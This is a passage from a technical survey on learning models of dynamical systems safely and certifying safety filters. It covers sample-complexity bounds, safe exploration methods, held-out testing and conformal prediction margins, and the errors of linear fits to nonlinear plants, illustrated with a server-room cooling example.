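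A proof for a log of fixed length must account for the similarity between consecutive states. One approach is to cut the log into blocks, each long enough that the system's final state depends little on its starting state, and to count each block as roughly one independent sample. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) gives the block length as about 1/(1 − ρ) steps, where ρ measures how much of the state can carry over from one step to the next. With ρ = 0.99, a log of 10,000 transitions would count as about 100 samples.

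Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues showed in *Learning Without Mixing* (2018) that this penalty is unnecessary. Their bound improves as ρ approaches 1. When disturbances die away slowly they accumulate, so the state moves further and its coefficient can be estimated more accurately. By the formula √((1 − a²)/N), the standard error with 400 transitions is about 0.022 for a = 0.9 but 0.007 for a = 0.99. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* extends the result to models that predict from several past states. The bound on the total squared error grows in proportion to the number of past states, so a model with five, like the one for Google's data centre, needs about five times as much data as a model with one to reach the same bound.

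Dean and colleagues use the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues for a controller that must stay within limits while it learns. Its action is u = Kx + η, where K is a feedback rule already known to be safe and η is bounded random variation. As before, the system is linear and the controller measures its full state. The feedback must also stabilise the system, and the disturbances and the added variation must average zero and be independent over time and across variables, without rare extreme values. η must also be no larger than the disturbances. If the log is long enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the errors in A and B are at most

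constant × (σ_w·C_u / σ_η) × √((n + m)/N) × a logarithmic factor.

Here σ_w and σ_η are the sizes of the disturbances and of the added variation, m is the number of actions, and C_u bounds how strongly the controller's actions respond to a disturbance. The log must contain at least about n + m transitions, multiplied by another logarithmic factor. Apart from C_u and the number of variables, the result is the simple formula σ/(s√N) again. Doubling the added variation reduces the data needed for the same accuracy by three quarters. C_u appears because of the feedback problem, since a controller that reacts strongly ties its actions more closely to the state.

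Whatever has happened up to a given step, the fresh randomness in w and η moves the next state and action by an unpredictable amount. Dean and colleagues prove that, in every direction, the resulting value has at least a fixed chance of lying √(λ/2) or more from zero, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of that randomness. Enough such steps give every combination of states and actions the variation it needs, even though the steps are not independent. If the disturbances are uniformly distributed, the proof guarantees a chance of only 1 in 346 per step. The real chance is much higher, so the theorem is unsuitable for calculating how long a log needs to be.

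The theorem is also hard to use that way because C_u and other terms in its bound depend on the true system, which the designer doesn't know. Dean and colleagues present the theorem as a guide to what makes a system easy or hard to estimate. For actual error bounds they suggest the bootstrap, which refits the model many times to resampled data and measures how much the coefficients vary. The margins in the previous section also depend on errors summed along each row, which can be √n times as large as the errors in this theorem.

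### Systems that need exponentially many samples

The bound above grows only with the square root of the number of variables, but it assumes that every state variable has a disturbance of its own. Without that assumption, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially. Tsiamis and Pappas, in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021), call a class of systems exponentially hard if, for some required accuracy and confidence, every identification method needs a number of samples that grows at least exponentially with n for the worst system in the class. They showed that such classes exist, so replacing least squares with a better algorithm would not avoid this growth for the worst systems in them.

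This can happen in a row of rooms. The temperature of the first room varies at random with a spread of 1. Each room in between takes on a tenth of the previous room's variation one step later and has no disturbance of its own. The last room has the temperature limit and disturbances of size 0.1. To estimate the effect of the neighbouring room on the last room with a standard error of 0.1, the designer needs 100 transitions if there is one room in between. Each further room multiplies that number by 100, so three rooms in between require a million. If every room had disturbances of size 0.1, each room's temperature would vary by at least that much, and 100 transitions would be enough for any number of rooms.

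*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) traces the earlier hardness results to this kind of noise, which leaves some combinations of states undisturbed. How much the resulting error matters for a safety limit depends on the new controller. Misestimating the neighbouring room's effect causes little prediction error while that room's temperature barely changes, as in the log. The error becomes dangerous once the new controller starts heating or cooling that room directly.

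The same paper describes a second difficulty that more disturbance does not remove. In its examples, the noise excites every part of the system and the coefficients can be easy to estimate, yet the number of samples needed to find a stabilising controller still grows exponentially with n. This is because some systems have nearly the same coefficients and produce nearly the same data, but no single controller stabilises both. The error a controller can tolerate shrinks so fast with n that a seemingly very good estimate is still too rough. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) finds that regret, which measures how much worse a controller performs while learning than the best controller would, can also be exponential in n, and that this factor can persist however long the controller runs.

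These are worst-case results, and they don't show how common such systems are. Engineers who know a plant's layout can look for the warning sign, a long chain of weak links between the controls and the safety quantity.

### Growing a set of safe actions

Deliberate variation uses up some of the room below the limit. Dean and colleagues account for this by treating the variation, η, as part of the disturbance and tightening the limits accordingly. In their simulated system with a position and a velocity, the maximum variation they could add fell as they narrowed the limits on the state and rose as the estimates of A and B improved, so learning from early data allows more variation later.

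Lu and colleagues start from an action that engineers know to be safe. In a data centre, this means setting the fans and the cold water very high, which is expensive but keeps the air cool. They then look for the largest ball of actions around it such that any sequence chosen from the ball keeps the temperature within its limit for a set number of steps. This must hold for every model within the error bound of the fitted one. The controller then picks actions from the ball at random, refits the model, recalculates the error bound, and enlarges the ball.

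In the server room, the safe action is full cooling, and the ball is a range of settings from some minimum up to 1. If the designer knows the model exactly and ignores disturbances, the minimum is 0.8, because 0.8 holds the temperature steady at 2. If the action coefficient of −0.5 may be off by 0.05, the minimum rises to 0.89. If it may be off by 0.1, the minimum rises to 1, and the range contains only full cooling. A log of only full cooling carries no information about the action coefficient, so the process can't start.

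Lu and colleagues had the same difficulty in a simulation adapted from a model of one cooling unit at Google, with five state variables and two actions, fan speed and water flow. Even with the true coefficients as its estimate, the algorithm could choose only the known safe action when the error bound exceeded 2.15 per cent of the coefficients' overall size. The designer therefore needs a fairly accurate model, or a small ball already known to be safe, before exploration can begin.

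A second simulation compared exploring within one growing ball and within up to 14 balls, with later balls centred on safe actions at the edges of earlier ones. After 20,000 transitions, the overall error was 0.0075 with one ball and 0.0045 with many. The calculated bounds were four to five times as large, at 0.0305 and 0.0224. Both runs had equally long logs and the same noise, so the formula implies that λ_min was almost twice as large with many balls. Collecting 20,000 transitions on a single unit takes 166 hours, but a data centre can explore on several units at once.

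Two features of the method weaken its guarantee. Finding the most harmful model is a non-convex problem, and the algorithm searches for it by adjusting A, B and the actions in turn. This search can miss the worst case, so a ball that passes may still be unsafe. The simulations also tested only whether the expected temperature stays within the limit, with no allowance for noise.

Choosing actions from the balls also requires more data, because every action in them has to be safe in any order and at any current temperature. Settings drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1 have a spread of only 0.058. Suppose instead that the controller runs at full cooling until the room is down to about 1.5, then switches the unit off for one step. The room warms to 1.95, and six steps at full power bring it back to about 1.5. The part of the action that the temperature does not explain now has a spread of about 0.29,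 five times as large, so the log can be about 25 times shorter. To use this schedule, the designer needs to know only that a room at 1.5 warms by less than 0.5 in one step without cooling, and that full cooling is safe from any temperature below the limit.

### Choosing the next safe experiment

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a designer can learn a system safely at all. The system has the form x′ = Ax, with no action or noise. The designer knows that A satisfies certain linear inequalities, and the limits on the state are also linear. In each experiment, the designer starts the system in a chosen state, at a known cost, and observes the next state. A starting state is safe if the next state would stay within the limits for every matrix still consistent with the data.

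For a given start, finding the matrix that comes closest to breaking a limit is a linear program, meaning a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly and exactly. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Replacing the inner search over matrices with its dual turns the search for the safe start with the lowest objective value into one larger linear program.

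If the cheapest safe start is a weighted sum of earlier ones, its outcome is predictable and adds no information, so the algorithm mixes in a little of another safe start that is not such a sum. If every safe start is such a sum and several matrices still fit the data, the algorithm reports that safe learning is impossible. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that no other sequence of safe experiments would have succeeded either. When safe learning is possible, the algorithm finds A exactly after at most n experiments, the number it would take without any safety limit.

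This is possible because the system has no noise. If the zero state lies strictly inside the limits and the designer has some bound on every entry of A, then all sufficiently small starting states are safe, and without noise a tiny experiment gives as much information as a large one. Impossibility can therefore arise only when a limit passes through the zero state or excludes it, or when some entries of A have no bound.

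When there is noise, an experiment that starts from a larger state determines the dynamics more precisely. Suppose a single state must stay between −1 and 1, and each next state is a times the current one plus a disturbance of at most 0.1, where a may be anything from −4 to 4. The largest safe start is 0.225, because 4 × 0.225 + 0.1 = 1. One observation from there determines a to within 0.1/0.225, or 0.44. This first experiment is the least informative, but it makes larger starts safe by narrowing the range of a. If the true value is 0.9 and the disturbances happen to be zero, the next largest safe start is 0.67, which reduces the error to 0.15, and the one after that is 0.86, which reduces it to 0.12.

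*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023), a longer version of the paper, covers bounded disturbances and noisy measurements, and still describes exactly which starting states are safe for one step in these cases. It also adds a version with control inputs. If the state must stay within limits for two steps, half as many trajectories are enough under mild conditions, and if it must stay there forever, one is usually enough. These methods suit a robot that someone can return to a chosen position. Operators cannot set a server hall to a chosen temperature before every measurement, so the data there have to come from continuous operation.

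### Learning while the controller runs

Separate experiments take time during which the plant does not run at its best. A controller can instead learn during normal operation, and its performance is then measured by regret, the total extra cost compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2026) studies this for systems with one state and one action, x′ = ax + bu + w, and gives the control of a room's temperature as an example. It requires the expected next state, ax + bu, to stay within limits, so the actual state may exceed them by the size of the disturbance w. If the disturbance has a known bound, tightening the limits by that bound keeps the actual state within the original limits. Normally distributed noise has no bound, so no controller can guarantee that the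 state stays within fixed limits forever.

They prove that their algorithm is safe with high probability and that its regret after T steps grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms for limits on the state, including one by Dean and colleagues, had regret bounds that grow like T^(2/3). Over a million steps, these rates correspond to 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. In general, no algorithm can do better than √T, even without limits on the state.

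The older rate comes from exploring first and exploiting afterwards. Exploring for T₀ steps causes a performance loss proportional to T₀ and leaves model errors of about 1/√T₀. If the controller then runs close to a limit, each later step adds a loss proportional to the error, for a total of about T/√T₀ over T steps. The two losses balance when T₀ is about T^(2/3), so the total loss also grows as T^(2/3).

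Schiffer and Janson avoid the long exploration because the limit makes the log informative. They compare their algorithm with truncated linear controllers, which amount to a linear rule u = −Kx with a safety filter. If the rule in the server room is u = 0.35y, it is enough on its own up to a temperature of about 1.93, and above that the filter replaces it with u = 1.8y − 2.8. Disturbances push the room back and forth across that point, so the controller alternates between gains of 0.35 and 1.8. The log can then distinguish models that would fit equally well under a single gain, as it could when the operators changed their rule in the earlier example. The errors shrink like 1/√t during normal operation, and the sum of 1/√t over T steps is about 2√T. If the limit is so loose that the filter hardly ever acts, the problem is almost the same as one without limits, for which methods with √T regret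 already exist.

The theorem applies only in one dimension. The T^(2/3) results also hold in higher dimensions, but they require bounded noise and compare the algorithm only with linear controllers that never need a filter, which is a weaker standard.

Safe exploration does not require a linear model. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, use a non-linear model that assumes only smooth dynamics. It predicts the probability that a given control keeps the system safe, and how uncertain that prediction is. Like Lu and colleagues, they start from at least one control known to be safe, but they also need one that reliably brings the system back to where it can start again. In each round, they consider only controls whose probability of staying safe is at least 1 − ε on a cautious estimate, and try the one with the most uncertain prediction.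 Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the required probability from 90 to 70 per cent, which lets the algorithm try a wider range of controls and learn about more of the system, but the designer must accept more violations. The cautious estimate relies on a bound, supplied by the designer, on how sharply the safety probability can change from one control to another. Overestimating this bound keeps the exploration safe but slows it down.

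## What a held-out test can and cannot certify

The proofs so far assume a bound on the model's error or derive one from assumptions about the noise. Many designers instead measure the error on held-out data, which are logged trajectories they did not use to fit the model.

### Splitting the log

Holding out randomly chosen rows makes the test too easy. Google's data-centre model predicts each temperature from five earlier readings, so every reading appears in six rows, once as the outcome and five times as a predictor. With a random split, most of the numbers in the test rows also appear in the rows used to fit the model. Neighbouring rows also share conditions that nobody recorded, such as a clogged filter, and a flexible model can infer these from the rows on either side of a test row.

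Each trajectory should therefore go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. A designer with one continuous recording can cut it into long blocks and discard a short stretch between them. At least one test block should come later than all the training data, because the controller will run in the future, with older fans and in different weather. Anyone who compares several models on the held-out data and keeps the best one needs another held-out set to measure its error, since its score may be partly due to luck.

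### A high R-squared with the wrong action coefficient

The usual score for a fit is R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean. A temperature hardly changes between consecutive readings, so even a forecast of no change scores well.

Suppose someone measures the server room ten times as often, so that its temperature roughly follows y′ = 0.99y + 0.06 − 0.05u + w. Let w have a standard deviation of 0.03, and let the logging controller vary the cooling at random around 0.8 with a spread of 0.1. Consider three forecasts, the third of which has the wrong sign on the action coefficient and a constant that makes its average error zero. On a long held-out log, they would score as follows:

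| Forecast | R-squared | Typical one-step error |
|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 0.981 | 0.0300 |
| No change | 0.980 | 0.0305 |
| +0.05u instead of −0.05u | 0.978 | 0.0316 |

The wrong model has a high R-squared, 0.978, but a filter built on it would cut the cooling when the room gets too warm. Comparing both models with a prediction of "no change" reveals the mistake. The true model's mean squared error is 3 per cent lower than that prediction's, and the wrong model's is 8 per cent higher.

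Beating "no change" is still weak evidence, because a model that omits the cooling can do it too. Fitting a line to the held-out errors as a function of the action is a more direct check. If the actions varied independently of everything else, the slope estimates what is missing from the action coefficient, here −0.1. But the check fails if the old controller always set u = 0.5y, because the four models that fitted its log equally well would also have equal errors on held-out data from the same controller. The held-out data therefore need excitation too.

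Prediction errors over several steps can also reveal a wrong action coefficient. The model starts from a measured state and then runs on its own predictions and the logged actions. If the operators raise the cooling from 0.8 to 1 for twenty steps, the true room ends up 0.18 degrees cooler than it would have been, while the wrong model predicts that it ends up 0.18 degrees warmer. This gap of 0.36 degrees is three times the typical accumulated disturbance of 0.12. After one step the gap is 0.02, which is less than the typical disturbance. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that the prediction horizon used in training had a large effect on planning. The planner moved a simulated robot arm to its goal in 24.5 per cent of trials with a neural network trained on one-step predictions, and in 83.5 per cent with one trained on multi-step predictions.

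### Errors near the limit and in the unsafe direction

A plant usually operates away from its limits, so an average error mostly reflects ordinary conditions. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.03 on 9,900 of 10,000 held-out transitions and 0.12 on the 100 that start close to the limit. The overall root-mean-square error is 0.032, although the error is four times as large near the limit, where the filter has to act, as it is elsewhere. The designer should report the error on those 100 transitions separately.

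The sign of the error also matters, because only optimistic errors cause violations. R-squared doesn't distinguish a model that always predicts 0.1 too low from one that always predicts 0.1 too high. A useful report therefore gives the largest errors in the unsafe direction separately. For an upper limit, these occur where the observed value is furthest above the prediction. A lower average error doesn't guarantee a better filter, and in one simulation experiment, described later, it accompanied a worse one.

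A model that predicts accurately can also produce a controller that fails. Abduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, studied models in which a neural network turns the state into a longer list of numbers that evolve almost linearly. On four simulated systems that are unstable without control, all 40 standard controllers stabilised their own models but were unstable on the simulated systems. In one case the model predicted that two poles balanced on a cart would recover from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, but they fell. The usual stability test runs the model on its own predictions, whereas in operation the real dynamics produce each next state and the network encodes it again. When Abduweili and Liu forced the models to match a linear fit of the system near the target, all 40 controllers were stable. A designer therefore has to test the controller on the system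 as well as testing the model's predictions.

### The largest held-out error as a margin

Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)*, turn a held-out error directly into a margin. Their method, RAMPS, is a safety filter for a reinforcement learning agent that is still in training. It starts by fitting

z′ = Az + Bu + c

to a first batch of the agent's experience, where z is either the state itself or a list of learned features like those above. The largest one-step error of any variable on held-out data then becomes ε, and the filter assumes that no future error will exceed it.

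Each limit has the form p·z + b ≤ 0. In the server room, p is 1 and b is −2. For each of the next H steps, the filter requires

p·z_j + b ≤ λʲ(p·z + b) − E_j

where z_j is the predicted state after j steps. The factor λ is 1 − γ in the barrier rule from the first section. E_j is the accumulated error, ε times the sum of ‖p‖₁, ‖pᵀA‖₁ and so on up to ‖pᵀAʲ⁻¹‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the original server room may go from 1.8 to a predicted 1.85 at most, which takes a cooling level of 0.74. Without the barrier rule and the margin, 0.44 was enough.

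Like the predictive safety filter in the first section, RAMPS plans a sequence of actions but applies only the first, which it keeps as close as possible to the agent's proposal. It plans several steps ahead because some actions have delayed effects. In a simple pendulum model, a torque changes the speed in the current step and the angle only in the next one, so the action coefficient in a one-step constraint on the angle is zero. As the agent gathers experience, RAMPS refits the model and measures ε again.

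In the abstract's tasks, simulated robots learn to move. The table gives the average number of safety violations over all of training. The second column shows the best of three methods that treat safety as a constraint in the agent's training, without a model-based filter. SPICE is an earlier filter, used here with the same kind of learned features as RAMPS.

| Task | Best method without a filter | SPICE with learned features | RAMPS, plain linear fit | RAMPS, learned features |
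|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 620 | 459 | 193 | 172 |
| Cheetah | 122 | 169 | 7 | 26 |
| Ant | 1,221 | failed | 162 | 111 |

By these averages, the better version of RAMPS had 72, 94 and 91 per cent fewer violations than the best method without a filter. The abstract gives reductions of over 75 per cent for the hopper and over 92 per cent for the ant, slightly more than the paper's table supports. The comparison with SPICE suggests that much of the improvement comes from the filter rather than the learned features.

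The full version, *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026), adds a pendulum and a humanoid with 348 state variables and 17 actions. At each step, the filter searches for the largest H, up to five, for which the problem has a solution, and switches to a backup policy if no such H exists. Without the margin E_j, violations continued throughout training whatever the other settings. The plain linear fit had larger held-out errors than the learned features, so its filter kept a wider margin and interfered more. On the cheetah, this reduced both violations and reward.

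Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the state stays within its limits as long as no error exceeds ε and the filter finds a solution at every step. They say they can't guarantee the second condition in advance, but report that it held in over 98 per cent of steps. On the pendulum and the humanoid, the filter never needed its backup policy. Yet the two versions in the table above had 69 and 53 violations on the pendulum, and 137 and 154 on the humanoid. If the theorem is right, either some errors exceeded ε or the agent broke the limits before the filter was in place.

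### From the largest error seen to a bound

The next error can exceed the largest of 999 held-out errors. If the n held-out errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then each of the n + 1 errors has the same chance of being the largest. The new error therefore exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1), which is 1/1000 here. This bound doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model.

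With n = 999 held-out transitions, the probability of an exceedance is 1 in 1,000. A controller that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so this probability allows about 2.9 exceedances a day on average. To expect no more than one a year, the designer would need about a million held-out transitions, or a year of data. The 1 in 1,000 probability is an average over possible held-out sets. If the errors are independent, about one set in twenty gives a true rate above 3 in 1,000, or more than eight exceedances a day.

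An exceedance causes a violation only if the error is in the unsafe direction and larger than the distance between the prediction and the limit. In the server room, a filter with a margin of ε and no barrier rule keeps the prediction at or below 2 − ε. When the prediction equals 2 − ε, every upward exceedance is a violation. Suppose that half of the exceedances are upward and that the filter is active in a tenth of all steps. If exceedances are no more common in those steps than in others, they cause about one violation a week. An energy-saving program that keeps the room at its limit all day would cause about 1.4 violations a day. A barrier rule leaves some extra distance, so small exceedances don't cause violations. But the counting argument doesn't bound the size of exceedances, so an error after a fan failure could be many times ε.

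Ambadkar and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee, but it is much weaker than the one from this simple argument. They assume that the errors are independent draws from one distribution. For 999 held-out errors, their formula gives an exceedance probability of at least 0.08 per step, about eighty times 1/(n + 1). They add up this probability over the steps, so the guarantee is useless after 12 steps, or six minutes at one decision every 30 seconds. If they used 1/(n + 1), which is 1/1,000 here, the guarantee would last a little over eight hours.

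Consecutive errors in a log usually aren't exchangeable, even if the controller never changes, because one hot afternoon can cause many large errors in a row. The designer can treat each day as one sample and record its largest error, so the 20,160 transitions in the held-out week give seven samples. If days are exchangeable, the probability that the next day's largest error exceeds all seven is at most 1/8.

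### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the general form of this argument. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, describe its most common version, split conformal prediction. The designer chooses a score that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the absolute one-step error, calculates it for n held-out samples, and sorts the results in ascending order. For a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A new score stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α if it is exchangeable with the others. With 999 scores and α = 0.05, the bound is the 950th smallest score. With α = 0.001, it is the largest, as in RAMPS. For any smaller α, the position is past the end of the list, so the bound is infinite.

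The guarantee is an average over all situations. If 1 per cent of transitions start near the limit, a bound that holds 99 per cent of the time could fail on every one of them. A designer with enough data near the limit can calibrate a separate bound there.

A guarantee for a whole trajectory needs more data. Nath and colleagues divide the permitted failure rate by the number of steps. To keep the chance of any exceedance in a day of 2,880 steps below 10 per cent, this requires at least 28,799 held-out transitions, or about ten days of data. Using each day's largest error as the score requires nine held-out days, and consecutive errors don't have to be exchangeable. The thesis *Multi-step reachability with asymmetric conformal prediction for safety-critical autonomous systems* deals with controllers that make a new prediction from each new state. It calibrates the forecast with held-out errors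 from the different prediction horizons.

### When the new controller changes the errors

A new controller visits different states and chooses different actions from the logging controller. Under this distribution shift, the model's errors need not be exchangeable with those in the log. For example, one of the models that fitted the log with u = 0.5y was 0.65y + 0.6, which would let an energy-saving program switch the cooling off at y = 1.8. On held-out data from the old controller, this model's errors consist only of disturbances, say at most 0.1. With the cooling off, its error is about 0.45, far larger than a margin of 0.1, and more held-out data from the old controller would not have changed that margin.

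Nath and colleagues try to limit the problem by keeping the planner in a region that contains most of the calibration states. They note that their guarantee still assumes exchangeable errors, and support this assumption by collecting calibration data from randomised runs with varied starts and goals. In a simulated task in which an arm had to carry a cube below a height limit, the planner stayed safe in 94 per cent of trials with error margins and 31 per cent without them. However, the region restricts only states, so it would not have helped in the server room, where the data covered a temperature of 1.8 but not the action.

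**Certifying one finished controller.** Ma and colleagues avoid the mismatch by collecting the calibration data with the controller they want to certify. Their model is a neural network, but the method would work the same way with a linear model. They draw starting states at random, run the controller, and compare the true state at each step with the state the model predicted from the starting state. Conformal prediction turns these errors into an interval around each prediction. A new starting state passes if none of its intervals over the next K steps touches the unsafe region.

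They used 1,000 trajectories for calibration and then checked N = 2,000 new ones. If a share v of them passes, the theorem puts the probability that a whole run of K steps is safe at no less than

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − δ).

The square root accounts for the limited number of starting states, α is the failure rate of the intervals, and δ is the failure rate of the check. With the paper's values of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is at most 0.83, even if all 2,000 starting states pass. The certificate therefore cannot rule out a 17 per cent chance of failure, however safe the controller is.

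The theorem assumes that the conformal guarantee holds for every starting state, but standard conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. A run can become unsafe only if its intervals touch the unsafe region or the true state leaves those intervals, so subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α gives a bound that needs only the average guarantee. This lowers the result only slightly, from 0.873 to 0.870 before the last factor is applied.

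Ma and colleagues compared their training method with five others in seven simulated settings. When balancing a pole on a cart, their controller kept a high certified safety probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the others had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of the other methods did equally well on drones, but only because their drones learned to stay roughly in place. The certificate applies to one controller and one distribution of starting states, so retraining the controller or changing its margin requires new calibration runs. It also holds only if the controller observes the full state. A thousand runs with an uncertified controller carry little risk in a simulator, but on a real plant each of them could end in a violation.

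**Adjusting the margin during operation.** Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, let the controller learn while it runs, so no fixed set of calibration data can stay representative. They start from a physical model with inaccurate parameters and fit a correction that is linear in the action and non-linear in the state. The score is the error in the predicted value of the barrier condition, which means that the margin applies directly to that condition. Adaptive conformal prediction then changes the failure rate α used to calculate the margin after every step:

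α_new = α + η(α* − e)

where α* is the target rate, η sets the speed of adjustment, and e is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. An exceedance lowers α and so widens the margin. Every step without one narrows it slightly.

Summing this rule's updates over K steps shows that the number of exceedances is Kα* plus the net fall in α divided by η. While α is zero or below, the margin is infinite and no exceedance can occur, so α can't fall much below zero. With α and α* both starting at 0.02 and η = 0.005, a day of 2,880 steps has at most 62 exceedances, whatever the controller does and however the plant changes. But no action satisfies the constraint when the margin is infinite, so the filter needs a fallback for those steps.

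Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that the barrier condition holds with probability at least 1 − α at each step. But the update rule limits only how often errors exceed the margin in the long run, so all 62 exceedances could happen on the same hot afternoon. The margin also widens only after an error has exceeded it, by which time the room may already be too warm.

In their simulations, they trained controllers for a cart with a pole and for a drone 100 times each, and counted a run as safe if the system stayed inside its safe set throughout training. With a barrier function but no margin for model error, 19 per cent of the cart runs and none of the drone runs were safe. With the adaptive margin, 100 per cent of the cart runs and 98 per cent of the drone runs were safe. They note that the cart's result is within their target failure rate of 2 per cent, but that target applies to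 single steps. A 2 per cent exceedance rate per step would allow several exceedances in a run of a few hundred steps, so these results are much better than the guarantee requires.

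## What a linear fit gets wrong when the system is nonlinear

The proofs so far assumed a linear system, for which least squares can recover the exact coefficients from a long log with enough excitation. Few real plants are linear. In a cooling unit, for example, each further litre of cold water usually adds less cooling than the one before. Least squares still fits a line to such a plant, and the line can match the log very well. But a longer log doesn't remove the error from fitting a line to a curve, and that error can be large for actions the log doesn't cover.

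### The best line depends on the log

Suppose a cooling unit removes 1 − exp(−u) degrees per step at water flow u. At low flow, it removes almost one degree per unit of flow. At u = 1.5 it removes only 0.78 degrees in total, and no flow can remove more than 1, so no single action coefficient describes the unit correctly. As the log grows, the least-squares fit approaches the line with the smallest mean squared distance from the curve over the logged flows, so a log with different flows gives a different line. The table shows fits with a constant term to very long logs, each with flows spread evenly over a range.

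| Flows in the log | Fitted slope | Predicted cooling at u = 0 | Predicted cooling at u = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 1.30 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 1 to 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| True values | | 0 | 0.78 |

The line fitted to the first log predicts more cooling at u = 1.5 than the unit can deliver at any flow. Suppose the room follows y′ = 0.9y + 0.9 − cooling and has reached its limit of 2. Staying there takes 0.7 degrees of cooling, which requires a flow of 1.20. The line predicts that a flow of 0.80 is enough, so a safety filter would accept it. At that flow the unit removes only 0.55 degrees, and the room warms to 2.15.

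A test on held-out rows from the same range would not reveal the problem. Between 0 and 0.3, the line is never off by more than 0.007, and its root-mean-square error is 0.003. If random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, the curvature raises the mean squared error by less than 0.1%. A designer who suspects curvature can add a u² term to the fit, but would need about 4,800 rows for the term's estimated coefficient to reach twice its standard error.

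More data removes only the random part of the error. With 400 rows, the standard error of the predicted cooling at u = 1.5 is 0.08, and with 40,000 rows it is 0.008. The designer would then report 1.30 ± 0.02, although the true value is 0.78. The standard errors from the section on data measure how far the estimate is likely to be from the best line for that log, not from the truth. The bootstrap doesn't help either, because every resample comes from the same narrow range. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, which returns a probability distribution over the coefficients instead of a single estimate, is also overconfident if the assumed form of the model is wrong.

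### How far a linearisation holds

A regression line is not the same as a linearisation. A linearisation at a point is the tangent, which has the curve's exact value and slope there. Taylor's theorem bounds its error at a distance r from the point:

error ≤ (L/2)r²

where L is the largest size of the second derivative along the way, or in other words the fastest rate at which the slope changes. With several states and actions, r is the length of the combined change in all of them, and L has to hold in every direction. A margin m therefore covers the error only within the radius

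r = √(2m/L).

For m = 0.05 and L = 0.4, the radius is 0.5. In the cooling unit, the second derivative is at most 0.4 for flows above 0.92, so the tangent at 0.92 is accurate to within 0.05 up to a flow of 1.42. Its actual error there is 0.04. Doubling the radius requires four times the margin. Errors in the slope also use up margin. If the slope may be off by 0.06, the total error can reach 0.06r + 0.2r², and the radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.37.

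The formula doesn't apply directly to a regression line, which has some error even in the middle of the log. But in a long log, the errors of a fit with a constant term average zero and are uncorrelated with u, so the line must cross the curve at least twice within the logged range. For the log from 0 to 0.3, the crossings are at about 0.06 and 0.24. Elsewhere the error is at most L/2 times the product of the distances to the two crossings. With L = 1, which holds for all flows, a margin of 0.05 is enough up to a flow of 0.48. The controller can go somewhat beyond the log, but not close to 1.5.

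The designer has to get L from physics or from the manufacturer's data, because a log shows the curvature only where it has measurements. If the designer estimates a tangent from data, halving the range of logged flows makes the curvature error about four times smaller, but estimating the slope with the same standard error then takes four times as many rows.

### Separate lines for separate regions

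A designer can replace the single line with several. Five lines for the cooling unit, each covering a band of 0.3 between 0 and 1.5, would be off by at most 0.007, compared with 0.11 for a single line. But each line has to be fitted to data from its own band. If a log of fixed length covers the range evenly, each line gets a fifth of the rows and a fifth of the spread, so the standard error of its slope is about 11 times that of the single line. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of variables, and five bands for each of six variables make 15,625 regions.

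A controller can refit a linear model to recent transitions while it runs, instead of defining regions in advance. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) do this while training a reinforcement learning agent. Their algorithm fits x′ = Px + Qu by least squares to the last 500 transitions, and a safety filter uses the fitted model to correct the agent's proposed actions. The filter has no margin for errors in P and Q. It acts only when the current state is already unsafe, so it helps the system recover from a violation but does not prevent the first one.

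To decide which states are safe, they learn a barrier function B that is low at the start and high on unsafe states, the opposite of the convention in the first section. They estimate B's expected value after an action as a weighted sum of its values at recorded next states, with weights that depend on how similar the recorded states and actions are to the current ones. If B starts at η, is at least ν on all unsafe states and rises by at most c per step on average, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most (η + cT)/ν.

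The guaranteed safety probabilities on seven simulated tasks were between 0.57 and 0.97. The bound on c has to hold in every state, but the published formula takes the minimum over states. If the code does the same, c may be too small and the probabilities too high.

The agents still broke the limits often during training. A four-legged robot did so 105,113 times in 600,000 steps, and a pendulum 4,211 times in 50,000, though a pole balanced on a cart did so only 24 times in 200,000. After training, the controllers had no violations in five of the seven tasks. But in a task where a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, they had a higher safety cost than all four comparison methods, although two of those earned almost no reward. Majumdar and colleagues compare whole algorithms, so their results don't isolate the linear model's contribution.

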